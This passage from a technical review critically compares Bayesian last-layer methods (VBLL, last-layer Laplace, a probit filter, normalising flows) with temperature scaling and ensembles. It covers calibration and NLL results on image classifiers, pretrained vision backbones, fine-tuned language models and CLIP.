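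None of the four papers reports a calibration score for regression, such as the share of test targets that fall inside the stated 90% intervals. Harrison and colleagues' claim that VBLL improves calibration in regression therefore rests on the NLL, which also improves with accuracy.

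## Classification experiments with networks trained on the task itself

Bayesian last layers should help more on image classification than on small tabular regression, because large networks trained from scratch are usually overconfident and averaging softens their predictions. But some of the main comparisons leave out temperature scaling, which also corrects overconfidence.

### VBLL on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

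Harrison and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network with many channels per layer, for 300 passes over the training images. They tested VBLL both trained jointly with the backbone and fitted to an already trained network. The table gives averages over three runs. SNGP, a related method, puts an approximate Gaussian process on the features and modifies the backbone to suit it.

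| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.183 | 80.4% | 0.107 | 0.941 |
| VBLL, joint training | 96.4% | 0.022 | 0.160 | 80.7% | 0.040 | 0.913 |
| VBLL, after training | 96.4% | 0.024 | 0.176 | 80.7% | 0.063 | 0.831 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 96.3% | 0.010 | 0.133 | 80.4% | 0.210 | 1.048 |
| SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.149 | 80.3% | 0.030 | 0.761 |
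| Dropout | 95.7% | 0.013 | 0.145 | 80.2% | 0.031 | 0.762 |
| Ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.124 | 82.5% | 0.041 | 0.674 |

Both forms of VBLL beat the plain network on every metric. The ensemble has the best NLL on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SNGP beats jointly trained VBLL on ECE and NLL, but not on accuracy. Among methods that need only one pass through the backbone, last-layer Laplace is the best on CIFAR-10 but is worse than the plain network on CIFAR-100.

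Some of these differences are weaker than they look. On CIFAR-100, VBLL's accuracy gain of 0.3 points is about the same size as the plain network's reported spread (0.29). On CIFAR-10, the plain network's ECE of 0.028 has a reported spread of 0.028, so an improvement of 0.006 is too small to be meaningful unless that spread is a misprint. It may be a misprint, because the table also lists an ECE of 0.011 with a spread of 0.092 for the ensemble.

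The CIFAR-10 accuracy gain may also come from an uneven comparison. Laplace keeps the trained weights as the mean of its distribution, and averaging over that distribution rarely changes the top class when a network is this accurate. Yet the Laplace row is 0.5 points more accurate than the plain network, and both versions of VBLL fitted after training reach 96.4% with a spread of only 0.01. Most likely, the methods fitted after training started from a better network than the one in the first row. If so, an ordinary network can reach about 96.3% on this task, VBLL's accuracy gain nearly disappears, and part of Laplace's NLL gain also comes from the better starting network. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace row has exactly the same accuracy and spread as the plain network, so that comparison probably doesn't have this problem.

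Some Bayesian last layers did worse than a plain network. The baseline that Harrison and colleagues call Bayes by Backprop was a mostly deterministic network with one final Bayesian linear layer, trained by sampling its weights. Its NLL was 0.333 on CIFAR-10 and 1.611 on CIFAR-100, far worse than the plain network's. The generative version of VBLL did about as well as the plain network when trained jointly with the other layers, but when it was fitted after they had been trained, its NLL was 0.533 on CIFAR-10 and 3.026 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the methods that put a distribution over the last layer have NLLs from 0.831 to 3.026, so the choice of algorithm matters far more than whether the last layer is Bayesian.

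### Why last-layer Laplace gets worse on CIFAR-100

The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but here one can work out which is present from the error rate. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so overconfidence in any bin is at most that bin's error rate, and overconfidence alone cannot push the ECE above the overall error rate. On CIFAR-100 the Laplace version has an error rate of 0.196 and an ECE of 0.210, so some of its predictions must be underconfident. If nearly all of them are, averaging has lowered the mean confidence from about 91% in the plain network to about 59%, well below the Laplace version's accuracy of about 80%.

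*Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Its last-layer Laplace baseline kept the plain network's accuracy on four ten-class datasets, but had an ECE between 0.66 and 0.75. On MNIST the baseline had an accuracy of 98.02% and an ECE of 0.75, so it assigned an average confidence of about 25% to digits that it almost always got right. A posterior that is too wide can therefore ruin calibration with ten classes as well as with a hundred.

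The width of the posterior depends on the prior, because confident training examples contribute little curvature. Suppose a class has 500 training images, as in CIFAR-100, all with a feature value of 1 and all classified correctly with 99.9% confidence. With a prior variance of 1, they add 500 × 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.5 to the precision of that class's weight. The posterior variance is then 1/1.5 = 0.67, not much narrower than the prior. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, and the same calculation gives 1/6 = 0.17. Harrison and colleagues do not say how they chose the prior variance for their Laplace baseline, and that choice may account for much of the difference between the two datasets.

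VBLL is much less exposed to this problem. Setting the derivative of its classification bound to zero gives the best covariance for class k:

Vₖ⁻¹ = I/s + (1/λ) Σₜ πₜₖ φₜφₜᵀ

Here s is the prior variance, φₜ holds the features of training example t, πₜₖ is the probability that the softmax inside the bound gives to class k, and λ is the weight on the KL term, normally 1. VBLL has the factor π where Laplace has π(1 − π), so a confidently classified image counts almost in full. In the example with 500 images, the VBLL variance is about 1/500 = 0.002, more than 300 times smaller than the Laplace variance. The VBLL variance is smaller because its bound is loose, and this leaves less weight uncertainty to average over.

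A given width does more harm when there are more classes. Suppose two networks, one with ten classes and one with 100, both give their top class 95% and spread the rest evenly, and every class score has a variance v of 4. The approximate formula divides every score by √(1 + πv/8), which is 1.60 for both networks (π is now the usual constant). The top class falls to 73% with ten classes but to 53% with 100, because the other 99 classes all gain probability.

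The approximation contributes to the underconfidence. If the scores vary independently, the true average for the 100-class network is about two thirds, well above the approximation's 53%. For the ten-class network, the two nearly agree. A method that uses the approximation can therefore look well calibrated on CIFAR-10 but badly underconfident on CIFAR-100, even with the same posterior width.

One known fault of the Laplace approximation does not explain the reversal. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) studies why samples from Laplace approximations over all the weights fit the training data badly. Its example is the network w₁·ReLU(w₂x), which computes the same function at w₁ = w₂ = 1 as at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = ½, since only the product matters. These equivalent settings lie on a curve, but the Gaussian spreads along the straight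 line tangent to the curve at (1, 1). That line passes through (1.5, 0.5), where the product is 0.75, and (2, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input. The prior alone sets the variance in that direction, because the training data contribute no curvature there. Replacing the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights removes the fault, since the linear version gives the same output all along the line.

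In a last layer, no uncertain weight multiplies another, so the scores are already linear in the weights. Moving any distance in a direction that leaves every training score unchanged is harmless. The trouble comes from directions that change the scores but hardly change the loss, because the network is already nearly certain of its training images. A moderate step in such a direction raises the loss very little, and the quadratic approximation predicts only a small rise for a long step too. But a long step can make the network misclassify training images, which raises the loss steeply. The Gaussian therefore gives a good deal of probability to weights that have almost none under the true posterior.

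### Tuning the prior back to a point estimate

If the posterior is too wide, the obvious remedy is a narrower prior. *Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) tested this on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, a smaller convolutional network. The paper proposes a method that makes weights uncertain throughout the network and includes last-layer Laplace as one of its baselines.

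David fitted a single last-layer Gaussian and made predictions from it both by sampling weights and with the approximate formula. He chose the prior precision using the marginal likelihood, which gave a value near 4.9. As a control, he searched 100 values between 0.0001 and 10,000 for the precision with the lowest NLL on 5,000 validation images. The control rows are averages over three networks, and the other rows are averages over five.

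| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 74.3% | 0.096 | 1.040 | 0.370 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.3% | 0.028 | 0.960 | 0.355 |
| Laplace, drawing weights | 72.4% | 0.262 | 1.356 | 0.468 |
| Laplace, formula | 73.9% | 0.368 | 1.492 | 0.521 |
| Laplace, drawing weights, tuned prior | 74.2% | 0.096 | 1.043 | 0.372 |
| Laplace, formula, tuned prior | 74.2% | 0.096 | 1.042 | 0.372 |
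| Ensemble of five | 77.9% | 0.017 | 0.805 | 0.308 |

With the marginal-likelihood prior, both Laplace versions are much worse than the network they started from. They use the same Gaussian, so the difference in their ECEs (0.262 and 0.368) comes entirely from the prediction step. The formula gives the higher ECE, as the 100-class example suggests. Last-layer Laplace also raised the ECE on two other architectures, from 0.095 to 0.150 or 0.207 on a smaller Wide ResNet and from 0.134 to 0.220 or 0.324 on a VGG-11.

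Tuning the prior removed the damage but brought no gain. It selected a precision of 10,000, the largest value on the grid, for all three networks and both prediction methods. At that precision the weights hardly vary, so the method returns the point estimate. David concludes that last-layer Laplace did not usefully improve calibration here unless it reduced to the deterministic network.

That conclusion needs some care because David estimated the curvature from only 5,000 of the 45,000 training images and did not scale the estimate up to the full set. The data's contribution to the precision was therefore about nine times too small, which made the posterior too wide wherever the data should have determined it. David notes that changing the prior does not correct this.

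The result is also odd. The network was overconfident, and the best temperature was 1.38. If every class score had a variance of about 2.3, the approximate formula would divide all the scores by 1.38 and reproduce temperature scaling. A well-chosen prior should achieve at least part of that correction. It may have failed because the variance was largest for the wrong images. When the prior dominates, the variance of a score is proportional to the squared length of the feature vector, and long feature vectors tend to belong to images that the network classifies confidently and correctly. Softening those predictions raises the NLL. A fault in the search or the curvature could also explain the result, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

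Either way, temperature scaling, which has one parameter, did better. It lowered the NLL by 0.080 and cut the ECE by more than two thirds, using the same validation images as the search for the prior.

### Retraining ordinary layers on frozen features

Fitting a Bayesian last layer to a trained network often refits the layer's weights as well as adding a distribution over them. Refitting doesn't require Bayesian inference, and Jordahn and Olmos (2024) measured the effect of refitting alone in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*.

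They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 in the usual way, froze its backbone, and replaced the last layer with three randomly initialized fully connected layers. They then trained the new layers on the same images with the ordinary classification loss. They used early stopping on validation data, and this second stage was short, with the best validation loss coming after an average of 1.2 passes over the data. They also tried a variational version, in which the new layers output a mean and a variance for each hidden feature and the network averages its predictions over ten random draws. This method is related to the Bayesian last layer but is not an example of one, because its distribution is over features, not weights.

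| | Accuracy | ECE | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Original network | 92.53% | 5.88% | 0.494 |
| Temperature scaling | 92.53% | 4.40% | 0.297 |
| Retrained layers | 92.59% | 2.18% | 0.248 |
| Retrained, variational | 92.58% | 1.27% | 0.262 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Original network | 71.56% | 21.74% | 2.259 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.55% | 15.24% | 1.371 |
| Retrained layers | 71.26% | 7.07% | 1.133 |
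| Retrained, variational | 71.93% | 5.83% | 1.202 |
| **SVHN** | | | |
| Original network | 95.07% | 3.48% | 0.287 |
| Temperature scaling | 95.07% | 1.88% | 0.193 |
| Retrained layers | 95.10% | 0.43% | 0.184 |
| Retrained, variational | 94.76% | 0.47% | 0.220 |

Retraining ordinary layers halved the NLL on both CIFAR datasets and barely changed the accuracy. The variational version had a lower ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but its NLL was higher than that of plain retraining on all three datasets.

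Jordahn and Olmos suggest that joint training lets the backbone keep pushing training images further from the decision boundaries, which lowers the training loss without making the network more accurate. The new layers cannot do this when the features are frozen. Their controls suggest that the second stage matters. The three-layer version trained from the start in one stage had an ECE of 6.74% on CIFAR-10, worse than the original network's. Retraining lowered the ECE of a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 from 13.71% to 1.78%. A small convolutional network that did not overfit gained little from retraining. Its ECE fell from 1.04% to 0.76%, and it lost 1.7 points of accuracy.

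The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing than it looks in the table. Temperature scaling left an ECE of 15.24% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.8% in David's experiment and 1.26% for the 110-layer network of Guo and colleagues, so the temperature was probably poorly fitted. Jordahn and Olmos also tried six widths for the new layers and reported the best configurations, but made no such choice for the temperature-scaled baseline. Their original networks were also weak, with 71.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against 80.4% for the same architecture in Harrison and colleagues' tests, which left more room for improvement. The advantage of retraining over a well-fitted temperature could be much smaller than 0.24 in NLL. The advantage over the original network is too large for these problems to explain.

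### How much of VBLL's gain comes from the distribution

Harrison and colleagues did not include a temperature-scaled network or a retrained ordinary last layer in their comparison, but the effect of temperature scaling can be roughly estimated. In David's experiment, it lowered the NLL by 8% on a CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 0.096, close to the plain network's 0.107 here. The same reduction would bring the plain network's NLL from 0.941 to about 0.87, which is better than jointly trained VBLL (0.913) but about 0.04 worse than VBLL fitted after training. The two architectures differ, so this is only an indication, but it is consistent with the small NLL gain from joint training, which cut the ECE from 0.107 to 0.040 but the NLL by only 0.028. A confidence correction of that size normally lowers the NLL by more, so the jointly trained network probably separates the classes slightly less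 well than the plain network.

The advantage of VBLL fitted after training could still come from refitting the mean weights rather than from the distribution over weights. The procedure trains the last layer further on frozen features, much as Jordahn and Olmos did without such a distribution. The tables don't report predictions from VBLL's mean weights alone, which would have settled the question.

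In a small experiment in the appendix, Harrison and colleagues trained the joint version on CIFAR-10 with four different weights on the KL term and got nearly the same NLL each time.

| KL weight λ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test NLL | 0.160 | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.160 |

In weight directions where the data dominate the prior, the posterior covariance shrinks in proportion to λ. At λ = 0.001 the training set counts as if it were a thousand times larger, so almost no uncertainty remains about the weights in those directions. If training came close to the optimum, a network with practically no weight uncertainty scored as well as the standard VBLL network, and the improvement from 0.183 to 0.160 must come from something else. That could be the extra loss terms and their effect on the features, the separate noise variance that VBLL allows for each class score, or a weak baseline.

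The theory also predicts little gain from averaging on ordinary test images here, with 50,000 training images and only 640 features.

### Two studies from 2025

Villecroze and colleagues used a more flexible distribution for the last-layer weights, represented by a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that turns random Gaussian numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. They trained the flow to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training data and left out the KL term, so no fixed prior constrains the weights. They drew on an argument that a deep ensemble is a Bayesian method whose prior has been learned from the data, and aimed to match an ensemble without training several networks. For larger networks, they first trained an ordinary classifier, then discarded its last layer and fitted the flow to the frozen features.

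The table gives accuracy and ECE over five seeds for one model and for ensembles of five.

| Dataset | Plain network | Flow last layer | Five plain networks | Five flow networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.02%, 0.00 | 97.74%, 0.00 | 98.26%, 0.01 | 98.30%, 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.02%, 0.01 | 87.83%, 0.01 | 88.71%, 0.02 | 89.44%, 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.82%, 0.05 | 92.85%, 0.06 | 94.82%, 0.01 | 94.78%, 0.01 |
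| SVHN | 95.26%, 0.03 | 95.23%, 0.02 | 96.55%, 0.01 | 96.52%, 0.01 |

A single flow network matches a single plain network on both accuracy and ECE. On CIFAR-10, ensembling five plain networks raises accuracy by two points and cuts ECE from 0.05 to 0.01. Villecroze and colleagues say that their method does not consistently beat others that need similar compute, which they attribute to the simplifications that keep it tractable. They report neither NLL nor a temperature-scaled baseline, and they round ECE to two decimals, which hides small differences.

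The objective offers a simpler explanation. With the backbone fixed, the log-likelihood of a softmax classifier is a concave function of the last-layer weights. The mean of any distribution over those weights therefore fits the training data at least as well as the distribution does on average. Without a KL term, the objective doesn't reward spread, and the flow can always improve its score by contracting towards a point. Villecroze and colleagues expect the flow's invertibility to prevent a complete collapse, but an invertible flow can still produce an extremely narrow distribution. A nearly collapsed flow would behave like the plain network, which is what the table shows.

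Averaging over weights should matter more when there is little training data, and Friesacher and colleagues (2025) had only a few thousand compounds to learn from in their drug-discovery study. They found that sampling the last layer with HMC made the network better calibrated than the original and about as well calibrated as common uncertainty methods. Applying a separate calibration step to the better uncertainty methods improved the results further, so averaging over weights had not removed all the miscalibration. Tuning the sampled layer's prior on validation data also provides some of the adjustment that temperature scaling would.

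## Experiments on large pretrained image and language models

Most people who add a Bayesian last layer now start from a large pretrained backbone. Some freeze the backbone and train only a new last layer on its features (a linear probe), while others also adjust the backbone's weights for the new task (fine-tuning). Labelled data are often scarce in both cases, so uncertainty about the last layer's weights could matter more than it did with 50,000 training images and 640 features.

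### Linear probes with equal tuning

The most carefully controlled comparison is by Marković and colleagues, who put three kinds of last layer on frozen DINOv3 features. The first was an ordinary layer trained with the AdamW optimiser and then temperature-scaled. The second was VBLL with one variance per weight, and the third was their own probit filter. The five tasks were to recognise pet breeds (Oxford Pets), dishes (Food-101), flowers (Flowers-102), car models (Stanford Cars) and textures (DTD), with between 1,020 and about 75,800 training images.

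Every method had 30,000 training steps and a search of roughly 100 trials per dataset to choose its settings. Marković and colleagues used a tenth of each held-out set to choose the settings and the stopping point and to fit the temperature. They ranked every method's trials by the average of two consecutive evaluations, because ranking by the single best validation score would have handicapped the baseline. On Oxford Pets, it would have given the ordinary layer an unstable learning rate and a test NLL 0.032 worse than a steadier choice.

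On DINOv3-Huge, the largest backbone, the filter had the best accuracy and NLL on all five tasks. VBLL never had a lower NLL than the temperature-scaled layer, and the two layers' accuracies did not differ by more than 0.4 points on any task. VBLL's NLL was 0.388 on Stanford Cars and 0.217 on Oxford Pets, compared with 0.372 and 0.214 for the temperature-scaled layer. VBLL's advantage over a plain network in the 2024 CIFAR tests did not hold against a well-tuned, temperature-scaled layer.

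The settings the search selected for VBLL suggest a reason. One of them, the "KL ratio", is probably the weight on the KL term in the average loss per image. Its standard value would be one divided by the number of training images, or about 0.00012 for Stanford Cars. The search chose 0.00000014, which is more than 800 times smaller. On the other four tasks, the chosen value was about 10 to 2,500 times smaller than the standard one. A KL weight this small leaves little uncertainty in the last-layer weights, so tuning on validation NLL appears to have turned VBLL into something close to an ordinary classifier.

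A version of VBLL that keeps the correlations between features could do better.

### Where the filter's advantage comes from

The filter's largest gain was on Stanford Cars, where its accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary layer. This means it made about 39% fewer errors. Averaging over the weights cannot have contributed to this gain, because averaging never changes the filter's predicted class.

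Averaging probably contributed little to the NLL either. The calculation that gave an input-dependent temperature s(x) of at most about 1.007 for the filter on Food-101 gives at most about 1.05 for a typical image in Stanford Cars, where the selected process noise was 0.0000258 and the batch size was 256. Dividing every score by 1.05 could not lower the NLL from 0.372 to 0.257, so nearly all of that reduction must come from better mean weights and a different way of turning scores into probabilities.

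The filter differs from the ordinary layer in its likelihood, its prior and how it fits the weights. Its regression steps account for correlations between features, whereas AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Marković and colleagues did not normalise the features. Gradient training can be slow along directions in which features vary little, and the differences between similar car models may lie in those directions. This explanation is plausible but untested.

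Two further baselines would help show where the filter's advantage comes from. The first is a deterministic layer fitted with an optimiser that also uses the correlations between features, such as L-BFGS. If this matched the filter's accuracy, the advantage would be due to the optimiser. The second uses the filter's mean weights with an ordinary fitted temperature in place of s(x). The posterior would be unnecessary for ordinary test images if this baseline matched the filter's NLL.

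The ordinary layer's learning rate on Stanford Cars is a smaller concern. The search covered rates from 0.001 to 0.03 and selected 0.00101, so a lower rate might have been better. But VBLL reached almost the same accuracy (88.2%) with a learning rate well inside the range, which suggests that the lower limit did not reduce the ordinary layer's accuracy much.

### Smaller backbones and CIFAR-100

The filter did not win everywhere. The table gives the test NLL for cases on both sides.

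| Backbone | Dataset | Ordinary layer, temperature-scaled | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge | Stanford Cars | 0.372 | 0.257 |
| Huge | Oxford Pets | 0.214 | 0.171 |
| Huge | CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.203 |
| Small | Oxford Pets | 0.437 | 0.464 |
| Small | Food-101 | 0.387 | 0.408 |
| Small | DTD | 0.595 | 0.622 |

On DINOv3-Small, the filter had the lowest NLL on Flowers-102 and Stanford Cars but a higher NLL than the ordinary layer on the other three tasks. It also had a higher NLL than the ordinary layer on three tasks with the next larger model, two with the one after that, and none with the largest.

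This trend is hard to interpret because Marković and colleagues tuned every method only on DINOv3-Huge and reused those settings on the smaller backbones. They argue that this affects all three methods equally, and so changes the absolute scores more than the comparison. But the effect may not be equal, because the best process noise depends on feature scale and batch size while the best learning rate depends on other things, so one may transfer to a 384-feature backbone better than the other. The filter's growing advantage could reflect the size of the backbone, how far the backbone is from the one used for tuning, or both. Also, 69 of 598 runs reached their best validation score in the last tenth of training, mostly on DINOv3-Small and on Food-101, so those runs might have improved with more steps.

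That explanation does not apply to the CIFAR-100 result, because the backbone was DINOv3-Huge and the search covered that dataset. The filter was the most accurate of the three methods, by 0.3 points, but it had the worst NLL (VBLL scored 0.193), which points to miscalibration. The filter has no calibration step after training, and fitting a temperature to its outputs might have made up the difference in NLL. On CIFAR-10, the filter had the best accuracy, by 0.1 points, and the best NLL.

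The filter can also diverge. On Oxford Pets, it did so in about one in nine trials with the selected batch size and number of inner rounds, although all ten final runs finished.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

In a second experiment, Marković and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of DINOv3-Huge on ImageNet for two passes over the data, with five runs per method. The table gives the final scores on 40,000 test images.

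| | Ordinary layer, temperature-scaled | VBLL | Probit filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.80% ± 0.11 | 88.66% ± 0.04 | 89.04% ± 0.07 |
| NLL | 0.3891 ± 0.0015 | 0.4034 ± 0.0010 | 0.3744 ± 0.0010 |
| Brier score | 0.1669 ± 0.0008 | 0.1693 ± 0.0006 | 0.1628 ± 0.0003 |

The filter's lead is consistent across runs but small, at 0.24 points of accuracy and about 4% in NLL. VBLL again did worse than the temperature-scaled layer on all three scores.

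The gap was much wider early in training. After about 66,000 images, the filter had an accuracy of 83.9% and an NLL of 0.63, compared with 82.5% and 0.72 for the ordinary layer and 80.0% and 1.09 for VBLL. A closed-form update gives a usable last layer after a few batches, while gradient descent needs many small steps. This may be the paper's most useful result for someone who can only do a short fine-tuning run.

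Marković and colleagues also found that the filter took 8.7 hours on average to match the ordinary layer's final accuracy, NLL and Brier score, against 17.4 hours for the full baseline run. The speed-up ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 times across the five runs. No VBLL run matched those scores in two passes. The size of the speed-up depends partly on the choice of target, because scores improve slowly at the end of training and a small lead there corresponds to many hours.

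The ordinary runs fell short of the filter mostly in their probabilities. After one pass over the data, the filter had an NLL of 0.3758. No ordinary run got below 0.3872, although every one exceeded the filter's one-pass accuracy at some point. Averaging over the weights is again unlikely to be the cause, because if ImageNet features have about the same scale as those of the five probing tasks, the process noise used in these runs implies an s(x) of at most 1.01 for a typical image.

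One possible explanation is the likelihood. When a class score rises from 1 to 3, the filter's log-odds for that class rise about fourfold, from 1.67 to 6.6, whereas in a softmax they would rise threefold. No single temperature can therefore reproduce the filter's relation between score and confidence. The other possible explanation is that the filter's mean weights average over recent batches, roughly the last 150 to 370 under the same assumption about scale. The ordinary layer had a constant learning rate, so its weights kept fluctuating until training ended. Decaying the learning rate towards zero, or keeping a running average of the weights, would give a deterministic layer some of the same smoothing.

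The result also depends on a rule for scaling the process noise with the number of training steps. Marković and colleagues chose the noise on runs of 781 steps, then had to reduce it for the full 5,004 in proportion to the inverse square of the number of steps. In a single test on DINOv3-Huge without this correction, the filter ended with an NLL of 0.4045, worse than the ordinary layer's 0.3891. With the correction, the filter's NLL was 0.3760. They derived the rule from the filter's steady state and checked its exponent on one backbone size.

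### How the number of training examples matters

Theory predicts that averaging helps most when there are few examples per feature. Harrison and colleagues tested VBLL in this regime with OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter language model. The task was to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The features for each review were the 12,288 numbers that the model's final layer produced at the last token (a word or part of one). They trained two linear layers and a VBLL classifier on these features, and an ordinary small network as the baseline. The training sets had 10, 100, 1,000 and 25,000 reviews, and the test set always had 25,000.

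Both the standard and the generative version of VBLL had clearly lower NLL and ECE than the baseline with few training examples. Harrison and colleagues present the scores as curves over three runs and claim this advantage only for the smaller training sets. This fits the theory, because ten reviews can determine at most ten directions in the space of last-layer weights and the prior determines the rest, whereas 25,000 reviews leave little uncertainty about any direction that matters.

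Harrison and colleagues do not mention temperature scaling for the baseline. A network with thousands of inputs can fit ten reviews perfectly and become almost certain of its answers, so much of the gap could be overconfidence. Temperature scaling is also least reliable with so few reviews, because a classifier that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten validation reviews right, and the best temperature is then zero. A Bayesian last layer with sensible default priors would avoid this problem. But Harrison and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay at the ten-review size, which normally takes labelled reviews beyond those ten, and they could have used those extra reviews to fit a temperature.

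On Flowers-102, Marković and colleagues had only ten training images for each of 102 classes, which gave them fewer training images (1,020) than features (1,280). VBLL still did not beat the temperature-scaled layer on NLL. However, the temperature was fitted on a validation set of about 700 labelled images, most of which would normally be used for training. The comparison therefore understates the drawback of holding out images for temperature scaling when labels are scarce. All three methods, including VBLL, also used the validation images to choose their settings.

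Neither experiment compares a Bayesian last layer that uses fixed default settings and no validation data to an ordinary layer trained on every available label. This comparison matters most when only a hundred labelled examples are available.

### VBLL with low-rank adapters

Adjusting all the weights of a large language model takes a lot of memory, so people often keep them fixed and train a small correction, called an adapter, to some of the weight matrices. In the standard method, LoRA, the correction is the product of two narrow matrices. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) combined adapters with VBLL in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*. They argue that LoRA corrections tend to collapse until they act along almost a single direction. This pushes different inputs towards similar features, which a Bayesian last layer cannot tell apart. They therefore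 used PoLAR, a variant that writes the correction as UΛVᵀ and keeps the columns within each of U and V at right angles to each other.

Xiang and colleagues trained the adapters and the VBLL layer together on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, with a full covariance matrix for each class. After training, they optionally replaced the learned covariances with a Laplace approximation centred on VBLL's mean weights. The six tasks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. The table gives the ECE and NLL for five of them, all with PoLAR adapters.

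| Task | Ordinary last layer | Last-layer Laplace | VBLL | VBLL, then Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 17.0%, 1.02 | 8.4%, 0.61 | 5.9%, 0.64 | 4.9%, 0.58 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 9.0%, 0.79 | 5.4%, 0.36 | 4.9%, 0.36 | 3.7%, 0.33 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 8.6%, 0.48 | 6.2%, 0.39 | 3.0%, 0.41 | 2.3%, 0.35 |
| WinoGrande, medium training set | 18.6%, 0.90 | 8.3%, 0.55 | 8.8%, 0.55 | 3.8%, 0.53 |
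| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.1%, 0.27 | 2.0%, 0.27 | 2.1%, 0.32 | 1.8%, 0.26 |

Combining VBLL with Laplace gave the lowest ECE and NLL on every task. The combination's accuracy was within about a point of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on each task, so the gains were in the predicted probabilities.

VBLL did worse on every task without the extra Laplace step, which suggests that its own posterior was too narrow, a fault that its loose bound would produce. On its own, VBLL had a higher ECE than last-layer Laplace on WinoGrande and BoolQ, and its NLL was higher on three of the five tasks and equal on the other two, although Xiang and colleagues write that it consistently beat last-layer Laplace on calibration across all the datasets. On BoolQ, its NLL was also worse than the ordinary last layer's. VBLL training still seems to give a better starting point, because Laplace around the VBLL mean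 beat Laplace around the ordinary weights on all five tasks.

Xiang and colleagues ran WinoGrande with a small and a medium training set, which gives some evidence on the effect of training-set size. The full method reduced the NLL from 0.90 to 0.53 with the medium set. With the small one, it reduced the NLL from 1.97 to 0.58 and the ECE from 20.5% to 3.9%. The NLL fell further with the small set mostly because the ordinary network was far more overconfident after training on fewer examples.

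The baselines include dropout, ensembles and several methods that put distributions over the adapter weights, but not temperature scaling. This omission could matter. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, and with the small training set the models were right about 77% of the time. A classifier with that accuracy and 77% confidence on every question would have an NLL of 0.54, better than the 0.58 of the full Bayesian method. With the medium set, accuracy was about 83%, and constant confidence would give 0.46 against 0.53. Temperature scaling would not make every confidence equal, so it might not reach these scores. But the scores do show that the Bayesian probabilities on this task were still some way from good, despite an ECE below 4%, and that an NLL of 1.97 is a very weak baseline.

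### Vision-language models without new training

Vision-language models such as CLIP can classify images without training on the task. They have an image encoder and a text encoder, whose final linear layers map images and captions into a common space. To classify a photograph, the model compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest. The score for each class is the cosine of the angle between the image and caption vectors (their cosine similarity), multiplied by a constant learned during training.

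In *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024) fitted a Laplace approximation to the last linear layer of both the image and text encoders. They estimated the curvature from 327,000 image-caption pairs, using a Kronecker factorisation and a separate posterior for each layer. Each image or caption embedding then has a mean and a variance for each coordinate. To approximate the average cosine similarity, they used the usual formula but added the variances to the squared lengths in the denominator. If the variances of an image's coordinates sum to 21% of the squared length of its mean, every similarity for that image shrinks by a factor of √1.21 = 1.1, which acts as a temperature specific to the image. The captions' variances differ between classes, so they can change which class is predicted.

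The comparison includes temperature scaling. Since a zero-shot classifier has no labelled data from the target task, Baumann and colleagues fitted the temperature on ImageNet validation images and used it for every task. They tuned one parameter of their own method, a multiplier on the curvature, on the same images. The table gives the ECE and NLL for a modest-sized CLIP model.

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Temperature scaling | Laplace on the last layers |
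|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 6.59%, 1.90 | 5.51%, 1.67 | 4.22%, 1.73 |
| Food-101 | 3.91%, 0.70 | 4.74%, 0.69 | 1.69%, 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.45%, 0.21 | 1.88%, 0.21 | 0.72%, 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.31%, 0.97 | 3.07%, 0.94 | 1.92%, 0.95 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 5.20%, 1.07 | 4.80%, 1.04 | 1.78%, 1.03 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 11.52%, 1.59 | 3.61%, 1.46 | 3.57%, 1.44 |
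| SUN397 (scenes) | 8.71%, 1.16 | 2.67%, 1.11 | 2.06%, 1.12 |

The Laplace version had the lowest ECE on all seven datasets. Its NLL was slightly better than that of temperature scaling on four datasets and slightly worse on three. Accuracy barely changed except on UCF101, where it rose from 59.8% to 61.4%.

These results are compatible, because a small calibration gap has little effect on the NLL. At a confidence of 0.8, a calibration error of 4.7 points adds about 0.007 to the NLL, and an error of 1.7 points adds about 0.001. So the Bayesian method's better calibration on Food-101 barely changes the NLL. The improvement would matter to someone who acts on the stated probabilities near a threshold, but very little to someone who wants better predictions overall.

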